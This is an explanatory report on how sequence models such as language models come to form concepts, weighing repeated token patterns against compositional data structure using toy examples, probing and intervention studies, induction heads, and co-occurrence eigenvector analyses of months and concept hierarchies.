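# Why sequence models learn concepts: repeated token patterns and compositional data

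## The question and the terms it needs

Sequence models are neural networks that learn to predict the missing or next symbols in a sequence from the others. The best-known are the large language models behind chat assistants. Nobody gives them a list of categories to learn, but researchers find quantities inside the trained models that behave like categories, objects or hidden states of the world. One of the two main explanations is that regularities among the symbols are enough to produce these quantities. The other is that they form because the data come from parts that combine, and keeping track of the parts is the most efficient way to predict.

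The symbols are called tokens. A token may be a word piece, as in a language model, or an integer code, as in many laboratory experiments. A vocabulary of eight tokens, each the code for a coloured shape, is enough to show everything the question needs:

| | circle | oval | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| blue | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The model receives only the integers. Nothing about the number 6 indicates that it stands for something blue or oval, or that it has anything in common with 5.

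In next-token prediction, the model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the eight shapes has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, at every position. If it gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69.

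The loss usually can't reach zero, because several continuations may be equally legitimate. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge*, Jones and McClelland (2025) trained a minimal network on 92 three-word sentences in which "robin can" continues with "grow", "move" or "fly", each a third of the time. The lowest possible loss for predicting the word after "robin can" is ln 3, about 1.10. They call this minimum the irreducible loss, and it totals 102.97 over all 92 sentences.

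### Four structures in one vocabulary

Different kinds of regularity can bring the loss below 2.08. One is a fixed string, such as 3 8 5 (red square, blue triangle, blue circle) at the end of every line of the data. If 3 8 occurs nowhere else, a model can predict the 5 with certainty without any notion of colour or shape.

Tokens can also form a pattern without a fixed string. Co-occurrence is how often two tokens appear in the same context, here the same line, compared with what their separate frequencies predict. If each token fills an eighth of all positions, chance would put a red circle and then a red oval in two given positions of a line 1.6% of the time. Suppose the actual rate is 4.2%, or 2.7 times as high, while a red circle and a blue triangle appear together at only 0.13 times the chance rate. After a red circle, a good predictor would raise the probability of a red oval and lower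 that of a blue triangle. Fixed strings and steady co-occurrence rates are both consistent token patterns, meaning that we can describe them in terms of the tokens alone.

Those exact rates result from two hidden processes that run side by side. One makes each line mostly red or mostly blue, with equal chances, and gives each shape in the line the favoured colour 90% of the time. The other makes the line mostly round (circles and ovals) or mostly cornered (squares and triangles), again with a 90% preference, and splits each class evenly between its two shapes. Each process is a factor, meaning one of several hidden processes that jointly determine each token. The tokens don't include the line's settings (its favoured colour and shape class), so a model has to infer them.

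An ideal predictor needs the belief state, which is the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. It contains all the information the past gives about the future. After 1 3 4, the probability that the line is mostly red is 99.9%, and the probability that it is mostly round is 10%. After 2 2 3, the probability of mostly red is also 99.9%, but the probability of mostly round is 90%. A predictor given both settings would reach a loss of about 1.34.

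The model can keep the two probabilities separate because the factors are conditionally independent, which means that, given the observed tokens, learning about one factor gives no further information about the other. This can easily fail. For example, if a single code stood for both red circles and blue squares, then after that code, learning that the line is mostly red would make it more likely that the line is mostly round, and two separate probabilities would lose that information.

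Parts can also nest, with shapes inside objects and objects inside lines. Suppose a triangle followed by a square of the same colour makes a house (4 3 or 8 7), and a circle followed by an oval of the same colour makes a person (1 2 or 5 6). If every line contains either two houses or two persons, the next token after 4 3 is 4 or 8, never 1 or 5. Both 4 3 and 8 7 are houses, though they share no tokens. Data has compositional structure when it is generated by combining reusable parts, whether those parts are side-by-side factors or nested in a hierarchy.

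### What counts as a learned abstraction

While a network reads an input, it computes lists of numbers called activations at every layer and every position. If the model has formed a concept such as "this line is mostly red", it is in these activations. Many things in the activations might correlate with redness, so correlation alone is not enough to call something a concept. In this report, a learned abstraction is an internal variable that takes the same value for different token sequences, that the model uses, and that carries over to new cases. These are three separate tests, and a variable can pass one and fail another.

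Sameness means that a colour variable should have the same value after 1 3 4 as after 2 2 3, because the differences between those strings don't affect colour. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe, a linear map fitted from the activations to some quantity to see whether that quantity can be predicted from the activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses the probe softmax(**W**(**h** − **h̄**) + **b**) for a category such as part of speech, where **h** is the list of activations, **h̄** is its average over the probe's training data, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

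With only eight tokens, a probe can score well by memorising the label "red" for each of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in which case its score is no evidence of sameness. Wang and colleagues therefore use a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They give every word type a random label, fit a second probe to those labels, and subtract its score from the original probe's score. The difference, called selectivity, is the part of the original score that memorising words can't explain.

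Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, add the further condition that an internal model counts as learned only if no equally simple map computes the same quantity directly from the input. The colour of the current token fails this condition if the eight tokens enter the network as eight on/off inputs, because adding up four of those inputs gives the colour.

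Even if the probe passes all of this, the network may not use what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To test for use, researchers need to change the activations and see how the predictions change. If a researcher changes the colour variable from red to blue, probability should move from tokens 1–4 to tokens 5–8, and the balance of round and cornered shapes should stay the same. Checking that balance is necessary because an edit that wrecks the whole computation will change the predictions too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also requires that a causal edit leave unrelated information alone.

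Experiments show that a model doesn't always use the information a probe can read from its activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into many small features and then removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count at the objects' positions, but swapping in different activations there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, such swaps did flip the answer at positions where probes recovered little about the count. Probing and intervening therefore test different things, and neither is a stricter version of the other.

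Wang and colleagues also made a measurement that falls somewhere between the two. They measured how much of the next-token loss's sensitivity to the activations lies along a concept probe's directions, compared with random directions and those of the control probe. They did this for 12 lexical, syntactic and semantic concepts, at 19 points in the training of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The first clear peak in this sensitivity came before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This is decent evidence that the prediction loss bears on these concepts directly as they form. But the measurement isn't an intervention, and it doesn't show which property of the text made the concept useful to learn.

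Researchers test carry-over with held-out combinations. In the shape data, they would withhold from training every line that is both mostly blue and mostly cornered. The training data would still include tokens 7 and 8 as exceptions in other lines. A model with separate colour and shape variables should predict well the first time it is given a withheld kind of line, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that has memorised the other three kinds.

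Philosophers worked out the logic of this test long before language models existed. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells Gareth Evans's 1985 example of a toy language with 10 names and 10 predicates, which form 100 sentences. A speaker might know the meanings of the 20 words and a rule for combining them, or might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, and nobody could tell which from those 100 sentences. Quine and others doubted that any evidence could settle it. Evans proposed teaching the speaker one sentence with a new name, Fz, and then checking whether the speaker understands the same name with other predicates, as in Gz and Hz.

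Evans had to rely on behaviour because looking inside a speaker's head was not practical. Researchers can and should examine both a network's behaviour and its internals. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board position in noughts and crosses without containing anything worth calling a model of the game.

### The two explanations

Under the token-pattern explanation, models learn concepts from regularities among tokens alone. Tokens that appear in similar contexts call for similar predictions, so training gives them similar activations, and a category is a group of tokens with similar activations. Red shapes cluster because tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 occur together more often than chance predicts. This explanation doesn't require knowing how the data was generated, which is an advantage with natural text, where nobody knows. As direct support,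 Li and colleagues note that plain co-occurrence counts for words already contain a rough linear model of distinctions such as gender, or which capital belongs to which country, before any network is trained on them.

The composition explanation starts from the process that generated the data. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, state it for data from several hidden processes whose separate outputs are fused into one token, as in the shape codes. Good prediction depends on knowing the state of each process, so a network trained to predict should come to track those states. A model that tracked every combination of states jointly would predict just as well as one that tracked each state separately, so the loss alone doesn't favor either. The size of the representation may favor separate tracking, since ten two-way settings need 1,023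 numbers if the model tracks all combinations and 10 if it tracks each setting by itself. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, transformers, the design behind current language models, do learn the smaller representation when the factors are conditionally independent. This explanation also gives a reason for carry-over, since a model with a variable for blue that is separate from shape can use it for shapes it has not yet seen in blue.

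In both explanations, the compositional structure of the data reaches the model only as statistics over tokens. The 2.7 and 0.13 above, for example, come from counting pairs in data with two underlying factors. The explanations differ on which description of the data lets us predict what the network will learn.

This makes it different from a related, older dispute in cognitive science. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2008) argued that people acquire semantic knowledge as experience gradually adjusts the connections between simple neuron-like units, and that this accounts for how children's concepts differentiate and why some categories hang together better than others. According to Jones and McClelland, critics replied that a mechanism that only picks up statistical regularities can never arrive at genuine meaning. In a related objection, Fodor and Pylyshyn had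 argued in 1988 that classical symbolic systems guarantee that familiar parts can recombine, while neural networks have no such guarantee built in. Both of today's explanations fit Rogers and McClelland's view rather than the critics', since in both the variables come from learning on data. The composition explanation also treats recombining parts as important, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did, but it places the parts in the source of the data, and the network has to discover them.

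Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network computes, and what they should look for depends on which explanation is right. If token patterns are the cause, a table of co-occurrences should predict which variables exist and which sit close together. If composition is the cause, the number of parts should predict how many variables there are, and a tidy co-occurrence table could be misleading. Both explanations predict a direction for "red" in a network trained on the shape data, so finding one doesn't show which is right.

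Separating them requires changing the data. A training-data ablation removes, adds or alters one property of the training data and retrains the model. For example, one could erase the shape setting so that only colour persists through a line. Such a change usually disturbs other statistics too, so the ablation needs a matched control, which is a comparison data set that lacks the property under test but agrees with the original on other named statistics. For the shape data, the control could be a set of lines with the same co-occurrence rate for every pair of tokens but no hidden settings.

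## What fixed, repeated sequences teach a predictor

The simplest consistent token pattern is a string that always recurs unchanged. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that babies pick up such strings within minutes. In one version, a speech synthesizer spoke four made-up words (tupiro, golabu, bidaku and padoti) in random order for two minutes, in a flat voice and without pauses. Within a word, each syllable determined the next, but after a word any of the other three could follow, so each possible next syllable had a probability of a third.

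The infants then heard one three-syllable string at a time, repeated for as long as they looked at a blinking light. On average they listened for 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to strings with the same syllables in a new order. In a second experiment with different words, the comparison strings were "part-words", made from the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants had heard these strings too, but they still listened to them longer than to the words (7.60 seconds versus 6.77).

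Part-words came up only about a third as often as words, so the infants might just have noticed which syllable triples were common. A follow-up by the same group, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that infants use the probability of one syllable given the one before. Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations of the original finding across senses, subject matter and species.

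### Counting the states

Listening times show that infants can tell the strings apart, but not what they stored. An ideal predictor's loss is easier to work out. If a word can also follow itself, and each of the four words comes next with probability 1/4, the loss is log₂ 4 = 2 bits on a word's first syllable and zero on the other two. In the units used earlier, that is ln 4, or about 1.39 per word and 0.46 per syllable on average. A model that knew only that the 12 syllables are equally common would have a loss of ln 12, or about 2.48 per syllable.

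A lookup table that maps the latest syllable to the next one is enough to reach the minimum loss. We can shrink the table by grouping histories that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group is called a predictive state.

| Word | After the first syllable | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| tupiro | 1: pi comes next | 2: ro comes next | 9: any word |
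| golabu | 3: la comes next | 4: bu comes next | 9: any word |
| bidaku | 5: da comes next | 6: ku comes next | 9: any word |
| padoti | 7: do comes next | 8: ti comes next | 9: any word |

The 12 tokens make 9 states because the four final syllables all imply the same future. The predictor doesn't need a separate variable for which word it is in. A probe could still read the word perfectly from the activations, since each syllable belongs to only one word. But a map straight from the input could identify the word equally well, so this variable fails the condition that Li and colleagues set. The only useful variable that groups different tokens is "a word has just ended". Even for this variable, the loss only requires equal predictions after ro, bu, ku and ti, and the activations may differ in ways that don't affect the prediction.

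If we change golabu to gopibu, two words share their middle syllable. There are now only 11 tokens but still 9 states, because pi belongs to two of them. After pi, a model that uses only the latest syllable has to split its probability evenly between ro and bu. This adds one bit in half of all words, which raises the total from 2 bits per word to 2.5. To get back to 2, the model must keep track of whether the word began with tu or go.

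The same syllable follows both tu and go, so the difference between them only matters for a later prediction. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries its past only in its activations, so it has to keep a record of which one it read until then. A transformer can look back at the earlier token instead.

So a fixed string forces a model to form something more abstract than the current token only where different tokens have the same continuation or one token has several possible continuations. Most syllables in the original stream meet neither condition. Nothing the model learns from either stream would help it predict the syllables inside a fifth word, so little of it could pass the carry-over test.

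### What recurrent networks learned

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained recurrent networks on streams of this kind. At each step, the network receives its previous internal activations along with the next input, which gives it a memory. For one task, he put 1,000 consonants in random order and replaced each b with ba, each d with dii and each g with guuu. The six letters make seven predictive states. A random consonant follows a, the second i and the third u, so those three share a state. The first i, the first u, the second u and each of the three consonants have their own states.

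After 200 passes through the data, Elman tested the network on a new sequence. Its error was low on vowels and high on consonants, so it had learned how many vowels to expect. It also correctly predicted that a consonant was due, but not which one. Elman had coded each letter as six features, one of which was "consonant", and this weakens the evidence that the network learned the category itself.

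Elman removed that help in a second task. A program wrote 200 sentences from 15 words and ran them together into 4,963 letters, each with a random code. After ten passes, the network's error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on. The boundaries were a matter of degree, and Elman noted that two words that often occur together could look like one. He also warned against reading this as a model of how children acquire words. The result does show that the letter sequence contains information about word boundaries, and that a network trained to predict can extract it.

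In a third simulation, different tokens had similar continuations. Elman generated two- and three-word sentences from 29 words whose codes had nothing in common. He averaged the network's activations for each word and found separate clusters for nouns and verbs, with the nouns further divided into animate and inanimate. Tony Plate pointed out that averaging could produce such clusters even without learning, since words of one class follow similar words. Elman agreed that the clusters needed to be checked on individual occurrences of the words.

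Networks can keep more distinct activation states than they need. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar, in which the current state determines what can follow. The network could become a perfect recognizer of the grammar, but its activations encoded information about the whole path through the grammar. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025), researchers trained a small recurrent network on sequences where the string ABCD appeared among repeats of a default letter, E. A, B, C and D each had a distinct activation pattern, but E had many. If ABCD arrives at random, one pattern for E would have been enough.

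These patterns affect what the network computes. An earlier paper, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), reports that grafting activations from one point to another changes what the network remembers and predicts.

### How transformers store multi-token words

Many of the fixed strings in a language model's training text are words and names that the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has split up. Llama-2-7b, an open language model from 2023, receives "northeastern" as n, ort, he and astern. Many different tokens can follow a piece like "he", so the shared-syllable problem comes up constantly. Researchers call it detokenization when a model turns the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

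Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, fitted linear probes that identify nearby tokens from the activations at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. It did not drop this way at other tokens. One explanation is that the model overwrites the pieces once it has the unit. For a segment of *n* tokens that runs from position *p* to position *q*, they turned the effect into an erasure score:

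ψ = [δ(*q*, 0) + Σ *s*(*t*, *i*) δ(*t*, *i*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

Here δ(*t*, *i*) is the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the probe reading from position *t* gives to the correct token at position *t* + *i*. The sum runs over every position *t* in the segment and over *i* = −1 and −2. The sign *s* is +1 if the forgotten token lies inside the segment and −1 if it lies outside. On 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, and 44.9% of these were multi-token words or names. For Llama-3-8b the share was 5%. The method missed nearly all the words and names in the text for both models, so although erasure is a real effect, it is a poor way to list a model's vocabulary.

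Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a model represents a whole word when given it in pieces. They split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the activations at the last piece were closest to the model's input vector for "cats". In Llama-2-7b this happened for over 80% of words at the best layer, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. The split versions can rarely have appeared in training, so memorising those exact token sequences can't easily explain the result.

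For words split into several tokens, researchers inserted the last token's activations into a prompt to repeat a word. The model produced the full word in 64% of cases at the best layers, which is evidence that it can use these activations as a representation of the whole word, as well as evidence that they resemble one. It never produced the full word for 22.6% of the words.

Kaplan and colleagues also argued that the model recognises whole words, not just tokens that often occur together. A classifier distinguished real words from shuffled ones with 89% accuracy using the last token's activations, but only 61% using the second-to-last token's. This is evidence that familiar neighbouring tokens aren't enough for recognition, but a complete word is also a complete familiar string, so the test can't show which of the two the model recognises.

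More recently, Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the mechanism by swapping activations between paired inputs. In Llama-2-7b, detokenization of English happens in two steps in layer 1. Attention carries a signal from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and the layer's feedforward part combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, spread over 1 to 5 layers in some and 5 to 10 in others, depending on how the model encodes position.

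These units are good evidence for the token-pattern explanation. As Feucht and colleagues point out, nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". A model has to learn such strings whole, and a process that combines meaningful parts would not explain this.

### Copying strings the model has never seen

A string can also recur within a single document while being new to the model, like the surname of a character in an unpublished novel. The model can't have memorised such a string, but it can predict repeats by copying from earlier in the document. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that does this with two attention heads, the units that look back at earlier tokens. Suppose a line of the shape data contains 3 8, and later another 3. At the position of the 8, the first head records that the previous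 token was a 3. At the second 3, the other head (the induction head) finds the position with that record and raises the probability that 8 comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised strings don't help. "The token that followed this one last time" is therefore a variable that carries over to new cases, unlike the nine syllable states. The difference comes from the data. If every document repeated the same string, a lookup table would be enough, but when each document repeats its own strings, a general copying rule predicts better.

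In the models studied, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens. Removing heads from small models without feedforward layers gave strong causal evidence that induction heads produce most of this improvement. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational.

Repetition also affects how soon such a circuit forms. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) examines why attention that focuses on a few tokens tends to appear suddenly. In its simplest task, a model reads *T* random vectors of dimension *d* and must output a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has to learn both the function and which vector to attend to. Attention starts out uniform, so the last vector gets only 1/*T* of it and the model learns the function slowly. The attention gets no useful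 training signal until the model has started to learn the function. After that, progress on each speeds up the other, and the loss falls sharply.

The length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to *T*√*d*. If the relevant vector appears *B* times in the sequence, this becomes *T*√*d*/*B*, because the target is easier to find. Repetition across sequences also shortens the plateau. If one particular vector fills the relevant position with probability *p*, the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²), which is about 4 when *d* is 64 and *p* is one half. The model learns the function for the repeated vector first, which trains its attention to focus on the relevant position for all other vectors too.

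Zucchet and colleagues then trained transformers on a recall task that an induction head can solve. The model reads a list of key-value pairs and must give the value for one key. Repetition within a sequence made the ability appear up to 4 times sooner, and repetition across sequences up to 2 times sooner, even when the test data had no repetition. So if a model trained on data with the repetition removed has no induction head, training it for longer would test whether one forms later. Too much repetition, however, led models to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value.

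### From chunks to variables

Recognising a pattern with a gap that different items can fill is different from copying an exact string. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* (Wu, Dayan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learns both chunks and gaps by counting, without a neural network. It splits a sequence into the largest chunks it has learned and counts how often each chunk follows another. When two neighbouring chunks occur together significantly more often than chance predicts, it joins them into a new chunk. When several chunks appear between the same two neighbours, it groups them into a variable, which can become part of larger chunks. On four collections of text, the version with variables assigned the data a higher probability than a version that learned only chunks.

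They also ran a memory experiment in which 112 people recalled sequences of 12 colours. For 40 trials, one group saw the same sequence every time, BADF DCBF FEDB, where each letter stands for a colour. The other group saw BXDF DXBF FXDB, where each X could be A, C or E. Both groups then recalled sequences of the form DXBF FXDB BXFD. The group that had trained with the variable X recalled these faster.

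Wu and colleagues gave the same sequences as text prompts to GPT-2 and several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The language models predicted the new sequences no better after the variable training than after the fixed training. The same was true of a simple learner that tracks only which colour follows which. Wu and colleagues conclude that language models transfer abstract variables less well than people do. These models are now old, though, and the test measured what they pick up from a prompt, not what they would learn from training on such sequences.

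It's also unclear whether the people were using a variable. The chunk-only version of Wu and colleagues' program showed the same advantage from variable training. Two of the three four-colour groups in the new sequences, DXBF and FXDB, had already appeared in training, in different places. Someone who had memorised DABF, DCBF and DEBF as three separate chunks would therefore also have had an advantage.

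## How co-occurrence produces categories, circles and hierarchies

In Elman's model, nouns and verbs formed clusters because words of the same class tend to have similar neighbours. For simpler models, we can calculate each word's position from a table of co-occurrence counts.

### From counts to coordinates

Imagine 400 sentences that each mention one living thing and one property, with these counts:

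| | wings | gills | bark | petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| salmon | 20 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| oak | 10 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| rose | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Every row and column adds up to 100, so we would expect 25 sentences in each cell by chance. Dividing each count by 25 and subtracting 1 gives the excess over chance. It is 1.4 for canary and wings, −0.2 for canary and gills, and −0.6 for canary and bark.

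A singular value decomposition breaks a table into modes. Each mode consists of a pattern across the rows, a pattern across the columns, and a strength. The table of excesses has three:

| Mode | Strength | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals or plants | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| canary or salmon | 1.6 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| oak or rose | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

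The column patterns match the row patterns, with wings in place of canary, gills in place of salmon, and so on. Each cell is the sum, over the modes, of its row value times its column value times the mode's strength. For canary and wings, the first mode contributes 2.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 and the second contributes 1.6 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.8, for a total of 1.4. For canary and gills, the total is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

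The table doesn't contain the words "animal" or "plant", but its first mode still separates the two groups because canaries and salmon both rarely appear with bark or petals. A model that can store only one number per word does best to store this mode, so it represents canary and salmon identically. A second number distinguishes canary from salmon, and a third distinguishes oak from rose.

Word embedding models do this for a whole vocabulary. The best known, word2vec, gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from which words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, summarise its training data in a normalised co-occurrence matrix, with one entry for every pair of words:

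*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / (½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)])

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together in a short window of text, and *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*) is the chance rate, which is what that probability would be if the two words occurred independently. *M* lies between −2 and 2 and is 0 when the words appear together at the chance rate. Near that rate, it is almost equal to the logarithm of *P*(*i*, *j*)/(*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)). In the shape data, a red circle and a red oval appear together at 2.7 times the chance rate, so their entry in *M* is 0.92. The entry for a red circle and a blue triangle is −1.54.

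The rows and columns of *M* list the same words, so its modes are eigenvectors, patterns that the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, serves as the mode's strength. Karkada and colleagues build on a 2025 result that word2vec approximately learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each coordinate of a word's vector is the word's entry in one eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

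### Strong modes come first

A mode's strength also affects when a network learns it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed this in 2019 for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear steps between them. Suppose a network has two layers, with weights *a* and *b* along one mode, and the mode's true strength is *s*. The network's current estimate of the strength is *p* = *ab*. If *a* and *b* start out equal, gradient descent changes the estimate at the rate

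d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*)

While *p* is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2*s*, so a stronger mode grows faster. If all three modes in the example start at 0.001, they reach half their strength at times 1.6, 2.3 and 4.2. The network separates animals from plants first, then canary from salmon, and oak from rose last.

This order produces a temporary mistake. At time 1.9 the network has learned 79% of the first mode but only 21% of the second, so it predicts that canaries appear with gills 30% more often than chance. By the end of training it correctly predicts that they appear together 20% less often than chance. Children go through a similar phase when they attribute legs to animals that have none. Jones and McClelland mention this as one reason to study the order in which networks learn.

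They tested the theory on a small transformer, using the 92 three-word sentences described earlier. When they decomposed the eight living things by the words that complete their sentences, the resulting modes roughly followed the biological tree. The transformer learned in two phases. In the first, it relied almost entirely on the word just before the answer, which is enough to rule out "fly" after "robin has". In the second, slower phase, it learned to use the living thing one word further back. Information about the living thing had to pass through four weight matrices, compared with two for the word just before the answer.

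Jones and McClelland conclude that the course of learning can be predicted from the structure of the training data, as the 2019 theory implies. The similarities among the eight learned word vectors also correlated at 0.73, on average, with those in ten pretrained language models. But the transformer's feedforward part ended up having no effect, and its attention stayed almost evenly split. This made the model close to a linear network, so it is not very surprising that a theory of linear networks fitted it. Large models may behave differently.

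### Why the months form a circle

In the activations of language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle. Karkada and colleagues trace this to a symmetry in text: how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on the time between them. Four seasons are enough to show why this makes a circle. Suppose *M* has these values:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
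| winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| summer | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, so the matrix is called circulant. Multiplying it by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (1.6, 0, −1.6, 0), which is the same pattern 1.6 times as large. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also scaled by 1.6, so both patterns are eigenvectors. If we use them as the horizontal and vertical coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

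For twelve months, the eigenvectors are the waves cos(2π*km*/12) and sin(2π*km*/12), where *m* is the number of the month and *k* is the number of cycles per year. If *C*(*d*) is the entry for two months that are *d* apart, the eigenvalue of each wave is

λ(*k*) = Σ *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12)

with *d* running from 0 to 11. In real text *C* falls off smoothly as the gap between the months grows, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. The pair with one cycle per year makes the circle. The waves with two cycles per year are weaker, and they bend the circle into a saddle, the shape of a Pringles crisp.

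Years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve for them. A linear probe can read the year from that curve by adding up waves of different frequencies, as a Fourier series does to approximate a straight line. This would explain why researchers can decode dates so easily.

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and found both curves. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry. The activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, had the same overall shapes.

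The word "May" sits off the circle formed by the other months in the word vectors because its single vector also represents the verb. In Gemma, it moves back towards the circle across layers when the prompt makes clear that it means the month. Fixed co-occurrence counts can't produce that correction, so the model must be using the context.

### Why the circle survives the loss of its own data

To test this account, Karkada and colleagues set the entry for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from the edited matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the entries reconstructed from the vectors were close to the original ones.

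Their explanation is that many other words also vary with the season. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. They model this by giving each word *i* a favourite time of year *t*ᵢ, so that its probability at time *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)[1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)]

where *g* is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words are independent of each other once we know the season, the rate at which two of them appear together depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The matrix for all seasonal words is then circulant too. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the edit changes only 144 entries, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the edit can hardly tilt the leading eigenvectors.

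A smaller experiment supports this. It used a co-occurrence matrix of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the entries between months left empty. The resulting vectors still put the months in order, but they didn't when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

These experiments edited a table of counts. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would have a different effect because it would also remove the other words in those sentences. Researchers have deleted sentences this way for word pairs in analogies, such as king and queen, and Karkada and colleagues report that word vectors could still complete the analogies. The experiments here did not retrain Gemma on altered text, so the result for language models depends on the match between predicted and observed shapes.

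### How a tree comes out of pair counts

WordNet, a hand-built database of English, arranges concepts in a tree by kind. An owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) assumes that the entry in *M* for two words is positive and depends only on the number of links between them in this tree, falling as that number grows. In Wikipedia, the average entry falls roughly exponentially with this distance. The theory ignores how individual pairs vary around the average.

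In a simple hierarchy, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. One pattern over these words is positive for "plant", "flower" and "tree" and equally negative for "animal", "bird" and "fish". The word "organism" is equally far from both groups, so their positive and negative contributions to it cancel out. The same cancellation happens at every fork, which keeps the contrast between two branches separate from everything outside them.

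With the curve Nava and Wyart fitted, 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*) for words *d* links apart, the largest eigenvalue of this seven-word tree is 3.47. It belongs to a pattern that has the same sign for every word and varies only with the word's level in the tree. The next eigenvalue, 2.71, belongs to the pattern that separates plants from animals. Two eigenvalues of 1.80 follow, one for flowers versus trees and one for birds versus fish. Nava and Wyart prove that, for any regular tree and any positive, decreasing function of distance, the main split of a taller branch has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a shorter branch.

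The theory was tested on up to 5,000 sampled trees of 15 words for each eligible starting concept. The leading eigenvectors matched the predictions far better than they did with shuffled words, both for word2vec-style vectors and for the output vectors of Gemma 2B. But shuffled words are an easy baseline to beat, and the tests left out words with several common meanings.

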